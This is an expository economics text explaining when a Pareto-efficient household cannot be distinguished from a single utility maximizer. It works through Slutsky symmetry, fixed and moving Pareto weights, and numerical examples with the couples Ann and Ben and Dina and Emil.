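# When an efficient group cannot be told apart from a single utility maximizer

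## What the observer sees and what one utility maximizer would do

Economists usually model a consumer as one person with stable preferences who picks the best bundle of goods the budget allows. But households do much of the buying that economists study, and many contain several people who want different things. Spending surveys typically list what a family bought and what it paid. They seldom show who consumed the goods or whose preference decided the purchase. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, notes that most of the available data consisted of such household totals, and that empirical studies therefore routinely treated a family as if it maximized a single "family utility function".

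Suppose a group spends a common budget, and an outside observer knows the prices, the total spending and the total purchases, but not who consumes what or how the group decides. Whether the observer can tell the group apart from one person depends on how the group settles its disagreements. For one large class of groups, the observer can't.

### A couple and three goods

Ann and Ben are a couple who buy food, wine and heating. Food and wine are private goods, since Ben cannot drink a glass of wine that Ann has drunk. Heating is a public good within the household, because both enjoy the same warm room. The observer sees how much of each good the household buys, on many occasions and at many prices.

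A utility function assigns a number to every bundle of goods, with higher numbers for bundles the person prefers. Let Ann's utility be 2 ln f + ln w + 3 ln h, where f and w are the amounts of food and wine she consumes, h is the household's heating and ln is the natural logarithm. Ben's utility is ln f + 2 ln w + 3 ln h, where f and w are now the amounts he consumes. Ann gives more weight to food than Ben does, Ben gives more weight to wine, and both give the same weight to heating. Every price is 1, and the couple has 120 to spend.

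Suppose Ann and Ben buy 30 units of food, 30 of wine and 60 of heating, and split the food and wine equally. If Ann then trades five units of her wine for five of Ben's food, both gain. Ann now has 20 units of food and 10 of wine, Ben has 10 of food and 20 of wine, and no feasible change can help one of them without hurting the other. Such a choice is called Pareto efficient. The trade doesn't change the household's totals, so an observer who sees only those totals can't tell whether it took place. The observer therefore has to assume that the couple is efficient, and can test only what that assumption implies about their purchases over many occasions.

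Efficiency does not determine who gets how much. The couple could also buy 35 of food, 25 of wine and 60 of heating, with Ann taking 30 of the food and 15 of the wine, which is also efficient and much better for Ann. Plotting Ann's utility against Ben's for every efficient choice gives the Pareto frontier, a downward-sloping curve along which one of them gains only if the other loses. In this example, a single number, the Pareto weight μ, is enough to pick a point on the curve. Each efficient choice maximizes μ times Ann's utility plus Ben's for some value of μ. The even-handed choice corresponds to μ = 1, and the one that favours Ann to μ = 3.

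If μ stays at 1 while prices and total spending vary, the couple always spends a quarter of its money on food, a quarter on wine and half on heating. Its demand function, which gives its purchases at any prices and total spending, is therefore x/(4p_f) for food, x/(4p_w) for wine and x/(2p_h) for heating, where x is total spending and p_f, p_w and p_h are the prices.

Carol lives alone, and her utility is ¼ ln f + ¼ ln w + ½ ln h. She spends her money in the same proportions as the couple, so with their budget she would buy what they buy at any prices. Two accounts of behaviour are observationally equivalent when any data of the kind available fit both or neither. That is the case here, so more data on totals will never distinguish Carol from the couple. Even knowing for certain that two people live in the house would not reveal their individual utilities. *Static and Intertemporal Household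 Decisions* (Chiappori and Mazzocco, 2017) points out that a continuum of different pairs of individual utilities, each combined in its own way, produces the same household utility function.

### The marks of a single maximizer

Equivalence between a group and a single utility maximizer is an informative finding because most conceivable patterns of purchases do not fit any utility function. One person with fixed preferences has to respond to prices in a way that satisfies tight constraints on what economists call the Slutsky matrix.

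When wine becomes dearer, a buyer's purchases change for two reasons. Wine is now a worse bargain relative to other goods, and the buyer is also poorer, because the old basket costs more than before. The Slutsky matrix isolates the effect of the worse bargain. It gives the response of each good to each price when the buyer receives just enough extra money to keep the old purchases affordable. For good i and the price of good j, the entry is

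S_ij = ∂q_i/∂p_j + q_j ∂q_i/∂x

where q_i is the quantity of good i. The left-hand term of the sum is the plain response to the price. The other term adds back the effect of the compensation: a small rise in p_j costs the buyer q_j per unit of the rise, and ∂q_i/∂x is the part of each extra unit of money that turns into purchases of good i.

The couple's numbers show how this works. Let the price of wine rise from 1 to 1.10. Ann and Ben were buying 30 units, so they need 3 more to afford their old basket. With 123 to spend they buy 30.75 of food, an increase of 0.75, or 7.5 per unit of the price rise. Let the price of food rise by the same amount instead, with the same compensation, and their purchases of wine go up by 0.75. The whole matrix, at prices of 1 and spending of 120, looks like this:

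| Compensated response of | to the price of food | to the price of wine | to the price of heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −22.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Wine | 7.5 | −22.5 | 15 |
| Heating | 15 | 15 | −30 |

The table is symmetric, so the entry for food and the price of wine equals the entry for wine and the price of food. Everyday intuition about shopping wouldn't lead anyone to expect this, but it follows from maximization. The expenditure function gives the least money a person needs to reach a given level of utility. If the price of wine rises by a penny, that amount rises by a penny for each unit of wine in the basket, so the compensated demand for wine is the derivative of the expenditure function with respect to the price of wine. The two entries are therefore second derivatives of the same function with respect to the same two prices, and the order of differentiation doesn't affect the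 result.

The matrix is also negative semidefinite, which means that for any numbers v_1, v_2, v_3, the sum of all the products S_ij v_i v_j is zero or less. If the v's are small price changes, compensated purchases shift, on balance, away from goods that have become more expensive. In particular, no diagonal entry can be positive.

These properties follow from utility maximization, and Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, they also guarantee it. Uzawa (1989), in *Preference, Production and Capital*, which reprints their paper, credits Paul Samuelson with formulating this converse and suggesting how to prove it. The version in Border (2003), *The “Integrability Problem”*, requires a differentiable demand function that satisfies adding up, meaning that the buyer spends the whole budget. The Slutsky matrix must be symmetric and negative semidefinite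 everywhere, and the response of purchases to income must stay bounded while prices stay within fixed positive limits. Then some utility function exists for which the purchases at every budget are the unique best choice among the bundles that the demand function ever yields. Textbooks often also list homogeneity, meaning that doubling all prices and the budget leaves purchases unchanged, but this follows from adding up and symmetry.

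The proof is constructive, and Border works through it for a buyer of two goods. The same method works for the couple's three goods. Let e be the spending that would keep the buyer exactly as well off as prices change. Its derivative with respect to the price of food must equal the food bought, so ∂e/∂p_f = e/(4p_f), and similar equations hold for wine and heating. Solving them gives e = K p_f^¼ p_w^¼ p_h^½, where the constant K is larger for a better-off buyer. K therefore ranks budgets. To rank bundles, the observer replaces each price with the value implied by the purchases, for instance p_f = x/(4f). The result is a constant times f^¼ w^¼ h^½, and its logarithm is Carol's utility function, up to an added constant. The observer has made no mathematical error, but has derived Carol's preferences from the purchases of Ann and Ben, even though Carol does not live with them.

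This procedure depends on symmetry. If the price of food rises and then the price of wine, the compensation added up along the way must equal the total when the prices rise in the opposite order. Without symmetry, the two totals differ and no function e exists. Negative semidefiniteness then ensures that the bundles the buyer chose maximize the recovered utility function.

Lancaster (1975) adopted this standard for households in *The Theory of Household Behavior*. In his account, a household counts as acting like one individual only if its total purchases pass the tests that an individual's would, including having a symmetric and negative semidefinite Slutsky matrix. This is a standard for behaviour, and Ann and Ben meet it fully as long as μ stays constant.

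### From Samuelson's family to Chiappori's couple

This worry goes back to Samuelson's *Social Indifference Curves* (1956). He had proved that a society's purchases do not, in general, fit any single set of preferences, and then saw that the same argument applied to a family. Bergstrom quotes him as asking, "Who after all is the consumer in the theory of consumer's (not consumers') behavior?"

Samuelson's solution was to assume that a family agrees on how much each member's well-being should count. In the modern version of his theorem given in *Household Models* (Apps and Rees, 2007), the family maximizes a welfare function that increases with every member's utility. The simplest case is a weighted sum with fixed weights. As long as the function does not change with prices or anyone's income, the family's total purchases behave like those of a single consumer and do not depend on which member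 earned the money. *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand* (Varian, 1981) takes the idea back to society as a whole, showing that under certain conditions, a government that keeps maximizing a fixed social welfare function produces aggregate demand that looks like one person's.

In work published in 1974 and 1981, Gary Becker reached a similar result from narrower assumptions. He describes a family whose altruistic head is much richer than the others and makes gifts to selfish "kids". If the head wants every child to have more when the family is richer, each child's consumption after the gifts rises with the family's total income. Even the selfish members therefore try to make that total as large as possible, without orders from the head. Bergstrom shows that the argument needs more than altruism. In one of Becker's own examples, a husband reads at night by a lamp that keeps his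 wife awake. She turns down an electrician's secret offer to disable it, because her husband would respond to his loss by giving her less. Bergstrom constructs reasonable preferences under which she should have accepted. Losing the lamp changes the terms on which the husband can trade his own well-being for hers, and he may leave her better off than before.

By 1980 some economists had begun to see the family's resemblance to a single consumer as a defect of the theory. Marjorie McElroy and Mary Horney complained that Samuelson's approach made a family's choices "empirically indistinguishable from those of constrained utility maximisation" by an individual. They, and separately Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, modelled marriage as a bargain. They used a solution from the mathematician John Nash, in which the couple maximizes the product of the two partners' gains over what each could get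 without an agreement. What each could get alone depends on wages and incomes, so a change in a wage can shift the terms of the bargain as well as the budget. Bergstrom reports that under such bargaining the household's total demand will not in general fit any family utility function.

Apps and Rees think that this generation of critics dismissed Samuelson too quickly. They argue that his welfare function may well be the settled outcome of a conflict, and that Nash bargaining amounts to a particular welfare function that takes wages and incomes as additional inputs. That seems right. Both sides assume that the household maximizes something, but they disagree about whether what it maximizes stays the same when circumstances change.

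In *Rational Household Labor Supply*, Chiappori (1988) assumed less than either side. He assumed that two partners make Pareto-efficient decisions, without specifying a consensus, a head of the family or a bargaining procedure. His model has three goods, and the observer sees total consumption and the hours each partner works. This became the collective model. It covers both Samuelson's family, whose demand is unitary, meaning that one fixed utility function could have produced it, and couples who bargain efficiently, whose demand need not be unitary.

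*The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) describes a gap between what the collective model implies and what an observer can see. At any fixed μ, the couple's demand has a symmetric and negative semidefinite Slutsky matrix, just like Carol's. But nobody can observe the couple at a fixed μ, because μ may change when prices and incomes do, and the recorded purchases mix the direct effect of prices and incomes with the effect of any change in μ. We therefore start with the case in which μ is constant and derive the equivalence with a single consumer for couples in general, not just for Ann and Ben. We can then work out which changes in μ break the equivalence, look for the break in what people actually buy, and ask how much it reveals about the number of people behind the purchases.

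## Deriving the equivalence when the weights are fixed

If the weights stay fixed, an efficient couple buys what one consumer would buy, whatever the members' tastes. The proof for Ann and Ben relied on their logarithmic utilities, but the general proof needs much weaker assumptions. The first step uses convexity to show that an efficient choice maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The second shows that if the weights are the same at every budget, this sum reduces to one utility function of the household's total purchases.

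From here on, we scale the two weights to add up to one, so the first member's utility has weight μ and the second's has weight 1 − μ. This doesn't affect the group's choices, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no choice. Ann and Ben's even-handed choice, which had μ = 1 before, now has μ = 1/2.

### From efficiency to a weighted sum

For a couple with a given budget, we can plot every pair of utilities they could reach, with hers on the horizontal axis and his on the vertical. We then add all the pairs that are worse for one or both of them. The resulting set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

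Concave utility functions guarantee this. A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles gives a person at least the corresponding average of the two utilities. Suppose the couple can afford either of two lists of purchases, each with its own division between them. They can then also afford the average of the two lists, and can give each member the average of his or her two bundles. Each member then gets at least the average of his or her two utilities, so the midpoint also belongs to the set. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture.

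The pairs of utilities that both members would prefer to an efficient choice form a quadrant above and to the right of that choice's point, and none of them is feasible. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and here it must pass through the efficient point. The line has the equation a·u_A + b·u_B = c, with the couple's feasible pairs on the side where the sum is at most c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the quadrant extends upwards and to the right without limit, and a negative number would put some of its points on the feasible side of the line. Dividing by a + b gives the weights μ and 1 − μ, and no feasible pair has a higher weighted sum than the efficient choice. With more than two members, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, called a supporting hyperplane.

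The slope of the line is −μ/(1 − μ). Where the frontier is steep, raising her utility a little lowers his a lot, so a couple who choose a point there must be giving her a high weight.

In the other direction, maximizing a sum with positive weights always yields an efficient choice, because any change that helped one member and hurt nobody would raise the sum. Zero weights are more troublesome, as *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains. Suppose 100 of the couple's 120 buys everything Ann could want. If all the weight is on Ann, the sum is at its maximum whatever happens to the other 20, even if the couple wastes it. But the only efficient use of that 20 is to spend it on what Ben likes best. And if Ann's last few purchases add almost nothing to her utility, no positive weight on Ben will lead to that choice, because the couple would then take something from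 her to give to him.

Che and colleagues fill this gap by maximizing in rounds. The couple first maximizes Ann's utility alone and then, among the choices that tie, maximizes a sum that gives positive weight to both. A choice is efficient exactly when it survives some sequence of such rounds, and there never need to be more rounds than members. If the members consume private goods, have concave utilities and always want more, one round is enough, and the efficient choices are exactly those that maximize some sum with non-negative weights.

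Without convexity, weighted sums can also miss efficient choices in the middle of the frontier. Suppose a couple is choosing between three flats. The one near her work gives her a utility of 10 and him 0, the one near his work gives her 0 and him 10, and the one midway gives each of them 4. The midway flat is efficient, since either alternative would make one of them worse off. But its weighted sum is 4 for every μ, and one of the other flats always reaches at least 5, so the midway flat never maximizes a weighted sum of these utilities.

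There are two ways to repair this. The first is to let the couple toss a coin between the outer flats. If each of them cares about expected utility, the toss is worth 5 to each, so the midway flat is no longer efficient. Che and colleagues assume convexity throughout, and note that allowing every lottery over outcomes is one way to secure it. The second is to change the scale. If the utilities only rank the flats, their square roots do so equally well, and with equal weights the midway flat then beats the outer flats by 2 to about 1.6. This doesn't work if the utilities also have to describe the members' attitudes to risk.

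### One utility function for the whole household

Now fix μ. For any total purchases, the household utility function gives the highest weighted sum that the couple can obtain by dividing them:

U(q, Q) = the maximum of μ u_A(q_A, Q) + (1 − μ) u_B(q_B, Q) over all divisions with q_A + q_B = q

Here q lists the private goods and Q the public goods. Prices do not appear in the formula because, once the household has bought the goods, their cost does not affect the best way to share them.

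Suppose the couple chooses totals q* and Q* at some budget. Their division must be the best one for those totals, so their weighted sum equals U(q*, Q*). If other affordable totals had a higher U, the couple could have bought those instead, divided them in the best way and reached a higher weighted sum. That contradicts the assumption that they maximize it. So q* and Q* maximize U among everything the couple can afford, and a single consumer with utility function U would buy the same. The argument applies at every budget with the same U, so the couple's demand has all the properties of a single consumer's.

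U is also concave if the members' utilities are, by the same averaging argument as before. For Ann and Ben at μ = 1/2, U is 1.5 ln f + 1.5 ln w + 3 ln h plus a constant. This is six times Carol's utility plus a constant, so U ranks bundles as she does.

According to Chiappori and Mazzocco, an observer cannot distinguish the household's individual members because both partners pay the same prices. Any change in the price of Ann's wine also changes the price of Ben's, so the observer can treat the household's wine as one good. Free time is different, because each partner's wage is the price of his or her own time. Even so, a change in Ann's wage reveals only the combined effect of how much she values free time and how much weight the household gives her preferences, not each separately.

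The proof requires more than efficiency, and the difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- Efficiency with convexity: for every budget, there is a μ such that the couple maximizes the weighted sum with that μ.
- The equivalence: there is a μ such that, for every budget, the couple maximizes the weighted sum with that μ.

If Ann decides when wine is cheap and Ben decides when it is expensive, the couple is efficient at every budget, but the weight changes with the price, so the proof does not apply. *Collective household welfare and intra-household inequality* (Chavas, Menon and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about households with more general objectives. At any given prices and income, a weighted sum of the members' utilities can replace the household's objective, where each member's weight is the extra value the household places on a little more utility for that member. The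 weights generally have to change when prices or income change.

Samuelson's family shows that a household can behave like a single consumer even when its weights change. The family maximizes a fixed function W of its members' utilities. If W is curved, the weights that reproduce the family's choices differ from one budget to the next, but the proof still works with W in place of the weighted sum, and it does not even need convexity. The household's objective has to stay constant, and fixed weights are the simplest case. Whether the weights count as fixed also depends on how the observer writes the utilities. If Ann's utility is replaced by its exponential, which ranks bundles in the same way, the same choices require a lower weight on her whenever she is better off. "Fixed weights" therefore means that the weights are constant under some way of writing the members' utilities.

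For certain preferences, efficiency alone fixes the weights. Suppose each partner's utility equals the money they have left for private spending plus some value from a shared home. Moving one unit of money from her to him lowers her utility by one and raises his by one, at every budget. The frontier is then a straight line, and as long as both keep some money, every efficient choice maximizes the plain sum of the two utilities. Economists call this transferable utility, and Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that it reduces every model with efficient outcomes to a unitary one. The condition is demanding because an extra unit of money has to be worth the same to both partners, however much each already has.

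### Harsanyi's route in the other direction

A famous theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also connects groups to fixed weights, but it derives the weights instead of assuming them. By then, economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with a social welfare function whose form depended on each person's own value judgments. Harsanyi showed that consistency under risk leads back to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

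He assumes that the group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility. He also assumes that the group respects unanimity, so if every member finds two lotteries equally good, the group does too. The group's utility can then depend only on the members' utilities.

A small example shows why this dependence has to be a weighted sum. The group's utility is 0 when both members have 0, 3 when she has 1 and he has 0, and 2 when she has 0 and he has 1. A fair coin toss between the last two outcomes has an expected utility of 1/2 for each member and 2.5 for the group. Any certain outcome that gives each member 1/2 must also be worth 2.5 to the group, because both members are indifferent between it and the toss. Repeating this with other lotteries shows that the group's utility must be linear in the members' utilities, so it is 3u_A + 2u_B, where u_A is her utility and u_B is his. Rescaled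 to add up to one, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They are the same for every choice because the group has only one utility function.

Harsanyi therefore assumes that the group is a consistent maximizer and derives fixed weights, while the household proof goes in the opposite direction. His theorem does not by itself show that efficient groups must have fixed weights, because efficiency makes a group respect unanimity but does not make it obey expected utility. An observer of households wants to test for that kind of group-level consistency, and so cannot assume it. Philosophers still argue over whether Harsanyi's sum measures anyone's well-being, but their dispute does not affect what the couple buys.

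### A couple with three private goods

Dina and Emil buy food, clothing and travel, which are all private goods. Each has a logarithmic (Cobb-Douglas) utility function whose coefficients are the shares of a budget that person would spend on each good. In that order, Dina's shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Emil's are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

Let μ = 1/2. To find the household utility function, divide each good separately. Food has a coefficient of 0.6 in Dina's utility and 0.2 in Emil's, and with equal weights the best division gives her three quarters of it. They split the clothing equally, and she gets one sixth of the travel. Substituting these divisions into the weighted sum gives

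U = 0.4 ln(food) + 0.3 ln(clothing) + 0.3 ln(travel) + a constant

Each coefficient is the average of Dina's and Emil's. With 100 to spend and all prices at 1, the household buys 40 of food, 30 of clothing and 30 of travel. Dina consumes 30, 15 and 5, and Emil consumes 10, 15 and 25, so each accounts for 50 of the spending. If the price of food doubles, the household buys 20 of food and the same amounts of the other goods. One person with budget shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would make the same purchases as the household at any prices.

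Dina and Emil can also reach this result by taking 50 each and shopping separately. Dina then spends 30 on food, 15 on clothing and 5 on travel, the same as before. Browning and colleagues prove in *The Economics of the Family* that any efficient household can reach its allocation by dividing the money among its members and letting each spend their share as they like, provided that all goods are private, members care only about their own consumption, and their preferences have the usual convex shape.

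In this example, Dina's weight and her share of the money are equal, both one half, because utility is logarithmic. Chavas and colleagues show that a member's share of the money generally equals the Pareto weight multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the rise in that member's utility when his or her own money grows by one per cent, divided by the rise in the household's utility when total income grows by one per cent. For Dina and Emil it is always 1.

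Now suppose Dina needs at least 20 units of food, so that ln(food − 20) replaces ln(food) in her utility, while μ stays at 1/2. The couple now pays for those 20 units first and splits the rest of the money equally, so with a budget of 100 Dina gets 60 and Emil gets 40. Her second number is 1.2 and his is 0.8. With a budget of 200 she gets 110, which is only 55 per cent. If the budget is 100 and the price of food doubles, she gets 70. Her share of the money changes with the budget and the price of food even though her weight is fixed, and the household still behaves like one consumer who needs 20 units of food. An observer who found that the partners' shares of spending varied with prices therefore could not conclude that their weights varied too.

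### The members that could lie behind the same purchases

An observer who knows Dina and Emil's demand perfectly learns only three numbers: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Very different households produce the same three.

| Household | Members' budget shares for food, clothing and travel | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dina and Emil | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A couple with a dominant partner | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.25 and 0.75 |
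| Two people with the same tastes | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for both | any |
| Three people who each want only one good | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| One person | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1 |

Infinitely many combinations of budget shares and tastes fit the same household spending. The first member can have any part of the budget and any tastes, as long as she does not spend more on any good than the whole household does. The second member's spending is whatever remains, and his tastes follow from it. The observer also can't tell whether a good is private or public. If Dina and Emil travel together in one car that both enjoy in full, the coefficient on travel is still 0.3 and they buy the same amount.

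Which of these households is the real one would matter to anyone setting a tax. If the price of travel doubles, Emil loses five times as much utility as Dina. In the couple with a dominant partner, the member with a quarter of the money loses three times as much as the other. The household utility function gives the same total loss in both cases and does not show how it is divided between the members.

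An observer could also treat Dina as a dictator, setting her weight to 1 and her tastes to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004), in *Collective and unitary models*, mention this approach for couples in which both partners would spend an extra unit of money in the same way. It accounts for the purchases but assigns Dina a utility function that is not her own.

Even someone who knew both partners' tastes for goods could misread the weights, because partners may care about each other. Suppose Dina cares only about her own consumption, while Emil values her well-being half as much as his own. If Dina's weight is 1/3 and Emil's is 2/3, her consumption counts for 1/3 directly and another 1/3 through Emil's concern, for a total of 2/3, the same as his. The couple therefore buys and divides everything just as two selfish partners with equal weights would. Even an observer who saw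 what each of them consumed couldn't tell whether Dina had a low weight and a partner who cared about her, or an equal weight in a selfish couple.

Some of these ambiguities don't affect the members' welfare. Suppose that Dina needs 15 units of food and Emil needs 5, instead of Dina alone needing 20. With a budget of 100 and all prices at 1, she now gets 55 and he gets 45, which leaves each of them with 40 beyond basic needs, as before. The household's purchases are also unchanged at every budget that covers those needs. Browning and colleagues describe a general version of this shift in *The Economics of the Family*. They call such households welfare equivalent because any reform that helps or harms a member in one does the same in the other. The couples in the table are not welfare equivalent, and telling them apart requires information beyond total purchases or further assumptions about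 the members' preferences.

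## Finding which movements of the weights show in demand

So far, Dina's weight has stayed at one half at every budget, but in a real couple it may change. If food becomes expensive or Emil gets a better job, the balance between the partners may shift, and their purchases then change for a reason that can't arise for someone living alone. Whether the shift shows in the couple's total purchases depends on how those purchases respond to the weight, how the weight responds to prices, and how the two responses compare across goods.

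### The extra term in the Slutsky matrix

Let Σ be the couple's Slutsky matrix at a fixed μ, which is symmetric and negative semidefinite like Carol's. In the purchases that the observer records, prices and total spending x may also move the weight. A rise in the price of good j therefore changes purchases of good i in two ways:

∂q_i/∂p_j = (response at a fixed weight) + ∂q_i/∂μ × ∂μ/∂p_j

More spending also has a direct effect and an effect through the weight:

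∂q_i/∂x = (response at a fixed weight) + ∂q_i/∂μ × ∂μ/∂x

A Slutsky entry is the price response plus q_j times the spending response. The fixed-weight parts add up to Σ_ij, and the remaining parts share the factor ∂q_i/∂μ. Collecting terms gives

S_ij = Σ_ij + u_i v_j, with u_i = ∂q_i/∂μ and v_j = ∂μ/∂p_j + q_j ∂μ/∂x

For the whole table of responses, this is S = Σ + uv′, where the prime turns the column v into a row. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori published the result in 1998, and Browning and colleagues derive it this way in *The Economics of the Family*. The result requires little beyond efficiency and smooth demand. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, prove it for members who may share goods, care about each other or be bothered by each other's smoking.

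The number u_i is how much more of good i the couple buys when Dina's weight rises. The number v_j is the change in Dina's weight when the price of good j rises and the couple receives just enough money to keep buying its old basket. It is defined like a Slutsky entry, with Dina's weight in place of the quantity bought.

Since Σ is symmetric, any asymmetry has to come from the extra term:

S_ij − S_ji = u_i v_j − u_j v_i

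This is zero for every pair of goods if u is zero, if v is zero, or if one is a multiple of the other. Otherwise, symmetry fails for at least one pair of goods, and no single utility function could have produced the couple's demand. Every column of uv′ is a multiple of u, so the departure from symmetry has a simple form, which makes it possible to test for a second decision maker.

In Chiappori and Ekeland's geometric interpretation, a change in prices moves the couple's Pareto frontier and may also move the couple along it. Only the movement along the frontier can break the symmetry. This movement plays no part in the observed response to compensated price changes that leave the weight unchanged.

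### Three rules for Dina and Emil

Let all prices and total spending be 1, so quantities are also budget shares. Dina's shares for food, clothing and travel are still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Emil's are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so with equal weights they together buy 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A higher weight for Dina moves money from Emil to her, so u is the difference between their budget shares, (0.4, 0, −0.4). Clothing does not respond to the weight, because both spend the same share on it.

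If the weight stays at one half, v is zero and the observer sees the symmetric matrix Σ.

Now suppose that Dina's weight rises when food becomes more expensive relative to clothing, according to the rule μ = 0.5 + 0.1 ln(p_food/p_clothing). Then v is (0.1, −0.1, 0), which is not a multiple of u. When the price of clothing rises, Dina's weight falls, and the couple buys less food than it would if her weight were fixed. When the price of food rises, her weight rises, but this doesn't affect how much clothing the couple buys. The compensated response of food to the price of clothing is 0.08, while that of clothing to the price of food is 0.12. The two responses differ by 0.04 for every pair of goods, though the sign of the difference varies.

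The gap also appears in an ordinary price change. If the couple has a budget of 100, the price of clothing rises from 1 to 1.10, and the couple receives the extra 3 that its old basket now costs, its food purchases rise from 40 to 40.8. If the price of food rises by the same amount instead, and the couple receives 4 in compensation, its clothing purchases rise from 30 to 31.2. With a fixed weight, both increases would have been 1.2.

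Larger price changes show why no utility function can fit the couple's demand. Suppose the price of food gradually doubles, then the price of clothing does, and at each moment the couple receives just enough money to afford what it was buying. Its budget grows from 100 to about 164. If clothing's price rises first, the budget grows to about 161, whereas a single maximizer's budget would reach the same total in either order.

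The last rule also moves the weight with prices, but with a different result. Each partner has a price index, which measures how expensive that person's preferred mix of goods is. Dina's is P_A = p_food^0.6 × p_clothing^0.3 × p_travel^0.1, and Emil's index P_B uses his budget shares as exponents in the same way. If Dina has x_A to spend, x_A/P_A is her real spending, and its logarithm is her logarithmic utility plus a constant. Suppose the couple divides its money to maximize

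√(x_A/P_A) + √(x_B/P_B)

A little more money for Dina adds 1/(2√(x_A P_A)) per unit, and a little less for Emil takes away 1/(2√(x_B P_B)). At the best division these are equal, so x_A P_A = x_B P_B. For this couple each partner's share of the money equals his or her weight on logarithmic utility, and therefore

μ/(1−μ) = x_A/x_B = P_B/P_A

If the price of food doubles, Dina's index rises by 52 per cent and Emil's by 15 per cent. Her weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43, because money now buys more real spending for Emil than for her. With a budget of 100, the couple buys 18.6 units of food, instead of the 20 it would have bought at equal weights.

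At unit prices, v is (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which is −¼ times u. The extra term uv′ is then −¼ uu′, which is symmetric, so the observer finds no mismatch.

| Compensated response | Fixed weight | Weight follows the price of food relative to clothing | Couple maximizes the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food to the price of clothing | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Clothing to the price of food | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
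| Food to the price of travel | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Travel to the price of food | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Clothing to the price of travel | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Travel to the price of clothing | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The square-root rule makes purchases more sensitive to prices, since food and travel replace each other more readily than at a fixed weight. But a single person could respond in exactly the same way. The highest sum of square roots the couple can reach, once squared, is x/P_A + x/P_B, which is the real spending Dina would have if she received the whole budget, plus the real spending Emil would have if he received it. A consumer whose well-being depended on prices and spending through this formula would buy what the couple buys at every budget.

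As with Ann, whether the weight moved depends on how we write the utilities. It moved on the logarithmic scale, but if we write each partner's utility as the square root of real spending, both weights are one half at every budget. We can't tell from purchases which scale is right. Following Chiappori and Ekeland, if we read weights as power, a change in Dina's weight is meaningful once the scale is fixed, but a weight higher than Emil's does not show that she has more power than he does.

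As with Samuelson's family, only the welfare function has to stay fixed, and its shape does not matter. If Dina and Emil minimized P_A/x_A + P_B/x_B instead, they would care more about whoever was worse off, and μ/(1−μ) would be √(P_A/P_B). A higher price of food would then raise Dina's weight instead of lowering it, as under the square-root rule, but the matrix would still be symmetric.

### What the weight depends on

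Besides prices and total spending, the weights can also depend on distribution factors, which are circumstances that enter neither anyone's preferences nor the budget. Examples are divorce law, the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market, and, for a given level of total spending, who receives the income. In *Collective and unitary models*, Browning and colleagues sort households by whether the weights respond to prices, total spending, distribution factors, or some combination of them.

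| The weight depends on | Slutsky conditions | Do distribution factors change purchases? | Their name for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, spending and distribution factors | Fail | Yes | Collective |
| Prices and spending only | Fail | No | Distribution-factor-independent collective |
| Distribution factors only | Hold | Yes | Distribution-factor-dependent unitary |
| Nothing | Hold | No | Unitary |

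Economists agree about the top and bottom rows but disagree about the household whose weight depends only on distribution factors. Let Dina's weight be 0.3 + 0.4s, where s is her share of the couple's income. When she earns a quarter of the income, her weight is 0.4, and with a budget of 100 and unit prices the couple buys 36 of food, 30 of clothing and 34 of travel. When she earns three quarters, her weight is 0.6 and they buy 44, 30 and 26. Their purchases change although their total spending does not, so the couple violates income pooling, the property that purchases do not depend on which member receives the income.

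Yet at any given s, the weight does not change as prices and spending vary, so the couple has a fixed household utility function and a symmetric, negative semidefinite Slutsky matrix. A change in s replaces that utility function with another, much as the birth of a child might change what a single parent wants to buy.

That is why Browning and colleagues call the household unitary. Hurwicz and Uzawa's theorem guarantees a utility function wherever the Slutsky conditions hold, even if the function shifts with some outside circumstance. Browning and colleagues also argue that the line between distribution factors and influences on taste is blurred. For most of the personal characteristics that economists put into demand equations, one can argue equally well that they change what people want or that they change whose wants count.

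Browning and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers would call such a household non-unitary, and that the empirical literature, which uses this case more than any other, almost always calls it collective. The usual label has some support. They grant that household income, or a windfall that goes to the wife rather than the husband, would not normally count as an influence on taste, and it is hard to see why one person with one set of wants would buy more food because a payment arrived in a different name. But this argument depends on what the variable means rather than on the shape of demand. We follow their usage because a label that refers to the shape of demand keeps the two separate.

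On this usage, the couple whose weight depends on s shows that demand can be unitary without income pooling. Income pooling is also not sufficient for unitary demand. When Dina's weight depends only on the price of food relative to clothing, nobody's income affects it, so the couple pools its income perfectly but still fails the symmetry condition. A household can also pool income and respond to some other distribution factor, such as divorce law. Field evidence that purchases depend on who receives the income is therefore evidence against income pooling, but it does not test the Slutsky conditions.

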